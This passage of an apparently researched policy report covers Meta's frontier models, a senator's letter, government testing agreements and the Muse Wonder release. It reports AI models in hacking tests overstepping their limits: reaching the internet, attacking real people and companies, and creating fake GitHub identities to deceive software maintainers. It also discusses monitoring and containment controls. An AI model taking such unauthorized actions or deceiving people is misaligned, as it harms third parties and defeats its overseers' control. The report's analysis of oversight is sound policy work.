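In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, described the incidents at the three companies as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously attacking real people and companies (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She wanted federal standards for testing and containing such models, and a requirement to disclose incidents, before something worse happened.

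She asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency and, if so, which one, when, and with what information. This question is the most relevant to the dispute over government testing. A CAISI agreement would have given Meta an obvious office to notify. Meta may have notified an agency without one, but its statements to Reuters and Gizmodo do not mention doing so.

Blunt Rochester also asked about the cause. She wanted a time-stamped account of the incident, the full instructions the model had received, and transcripts that included its written reasoning. She asked who at Meta could approve running a model that was less likely to refuse hacking requests, whether Meta staff had watched the test in real time, and whether any Meta model had gained unauthorized access before.

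The timeline would be especially useful because Reuters did not report when the test took place. If the break-in happened before July 9, and Meta or Irregular noticed it at the time, Meta knew about it when it released the model to outside developers. If it happened later, or went unnoticed for weeks, the main failure was in monitoring.

Some of the letter goes beyond the evidence. Blunt Rochester wrote of the models' "successful efforts" to gain internet access from several closed environments. That description fits OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but by Meta's and Irregular's accounts, Muse Spark 1.1 had access by mistake. She also wrote that the models had acted "without specific tasking direction", although hacking was the task in at least Meta's case. The instructions and transcripts she requested would show how far the model departed from what it was told to do.

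She asked for a written response by September 7. It is unclear whether Meta sent one. Meta does not seem to have had a general federal duty to report the incident, since Congress had not passed a law on the subject.

### Whether an agreement would have made a difference

A CAISI agreement would probably not have prevented the break-in. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarizes the May agreements and mentions no terms governing how a private contractor sets up its network. An early government test might have warned Meta that the model was good at hacking, but Meta had already discovered this itself.

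OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI or its predecessor since 2024, and both had similar incidents, including three that Anthropic reported. The comparison is rough because their models were better at hacking and they may have run more tests. But these incidents show that an agreement isn't enough to keep a company's tests under control.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested models jointly with CAISI, also had trouble. It reported that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to deceive people who maintain real software. The institute described the 19 actions as a few connected behaviors, not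 19 separate incidents.

Unlike Irregular, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it had switched off some of their safeguards. Its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets, and they began building new network controls and real-time monitoring. Testing without safeguards is one of the main attractions of a CAISI agreement, but it is riskier, and each additional tester adds to the risk.

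An agreement might have helped indirectly. CAISI does joint research with the companies on how to test models, which could include rules for isolating a dangerous test. These rules would work best if they covered contractors, since Irregular's errors affected at least two developers. CAISI could also pass warnings from one company to another. All of this would depend on what companies chose to share, because NIST's description of the agreements mentions no duty to report an incident. Most likely, an agreement would have helped by letting the government hear about the break-in sooner.

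The pledge that Meta signed on September 29 addresses such incidents more directly. Duball reports that the signers committed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment through internal controls, and to have staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking. They also accepted outside evaluations and a board-level committee to review progress. But Stan found no penalties or timeline in the one-page text, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The pledge could be more effective if that board has the power to check whether companies keep it.

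### Muse Wonder

On October 12, Meta released two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that they matched ChatGPT and Claude in coding and in financial and legal work. This was Meta's third such claim that year, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Wang had made a similar claim about Muse Spark 1.3 in September.

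Constantin also wrote that the claim came without published benchmarks, although Meta did publish some in a technical summary called a model card. Riley (2026) discussed them the same day in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. Muse Wonder Full completed 13.1% of the tasks in a demanding test of legal work, against 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the closest rival in Meta's comparison. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, it scored 57.5% to Claude Opus 5.5's 46.3%, although Meta cautioned that this was not a controlled comparison. Opus 5.5 scored higher, 70.5% to 59%, on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a complete program from scratch.

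The best evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs its own tests. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on its overall index and Opus 5.5 scored 58, so Wang's claim was roughly right for those two models. The gap to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 could have been different. In April, the first Muse Spark had come fourth on one index with 52 points, while the leaders had 57.

That progress weakened one possible argument for leaving Meta out of government testing, which was that it had no frontier model. Whether it had one was debatable in June, but in October Meta was telling customers and investors that it did.

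Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, posed a "high" chemical and biological risk. It had reached the same conclusion about both earlier versions of Muse Spark that it had publicly assessed in detail. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers to catch others, then rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Meta as calling it "our most aligned model to date". Meta promised a full safety report soon, but customers could use the model before they could check that description.

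Riley and Pogorelec both mention a possible "high" rating only for chemical and biological risk, although in July Meta had not ruled out a "high" hacking risk from the less capable Muse Spark 1.1. The articles may have omitted a similar finding about hacking. Meta may also have changed its thresholds, since the model card refers to a "Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the "Advanced AI Scaling Framework" that Meta used in July.

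Muse Wonder also powers the paid version of Muse, a personal agent that can handle a user's email and calendar. When Meta launched the agent in September, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at the company, wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that its engineers assume it may be attacked. The agent runs in an isolated part of a cloud computer and never sees the user's real credentials. A separate program, which the agent cannot override, controls all its contact with the outside world. Irregular's test lacked this sort of barrier. Sheasha still expected the agent to make mistakes, and Meta offered up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws.

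These protections are part of Meta's own product. Outside developers who build on Muse Wonder through a programming interface have to design their own. Meta had advised developers using Muse Spark 1.1 to add such controls.

When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it did not say whether it would publish the model's weights. Constantin notes that Meta had opened a small model but kept its flagship closed, and that it was also undecided about opening Muse Spark 1.3. Publishing the weights under a truly open license would exempt Meta from some of the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

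In the United States, publishing the model could take it outside the August framework, which reportedly covers only closed models. But publishing it would also make an early government test more important, because Meta's "moderate or lower" rating depends on safeguards that users could then remove.

There is no public evidence that CAISI or any other agency tested Muse Wonder before its release. Meta was not on Axios' October list of companies whose top models the Commerce Department had reviewed. The list may have been incomplete, and a test could have taken place without an announcement. In its April safety report, Meta named the outside organizations that helped test Muse Spark, so the full report on Muse Wonder might name any government tester.
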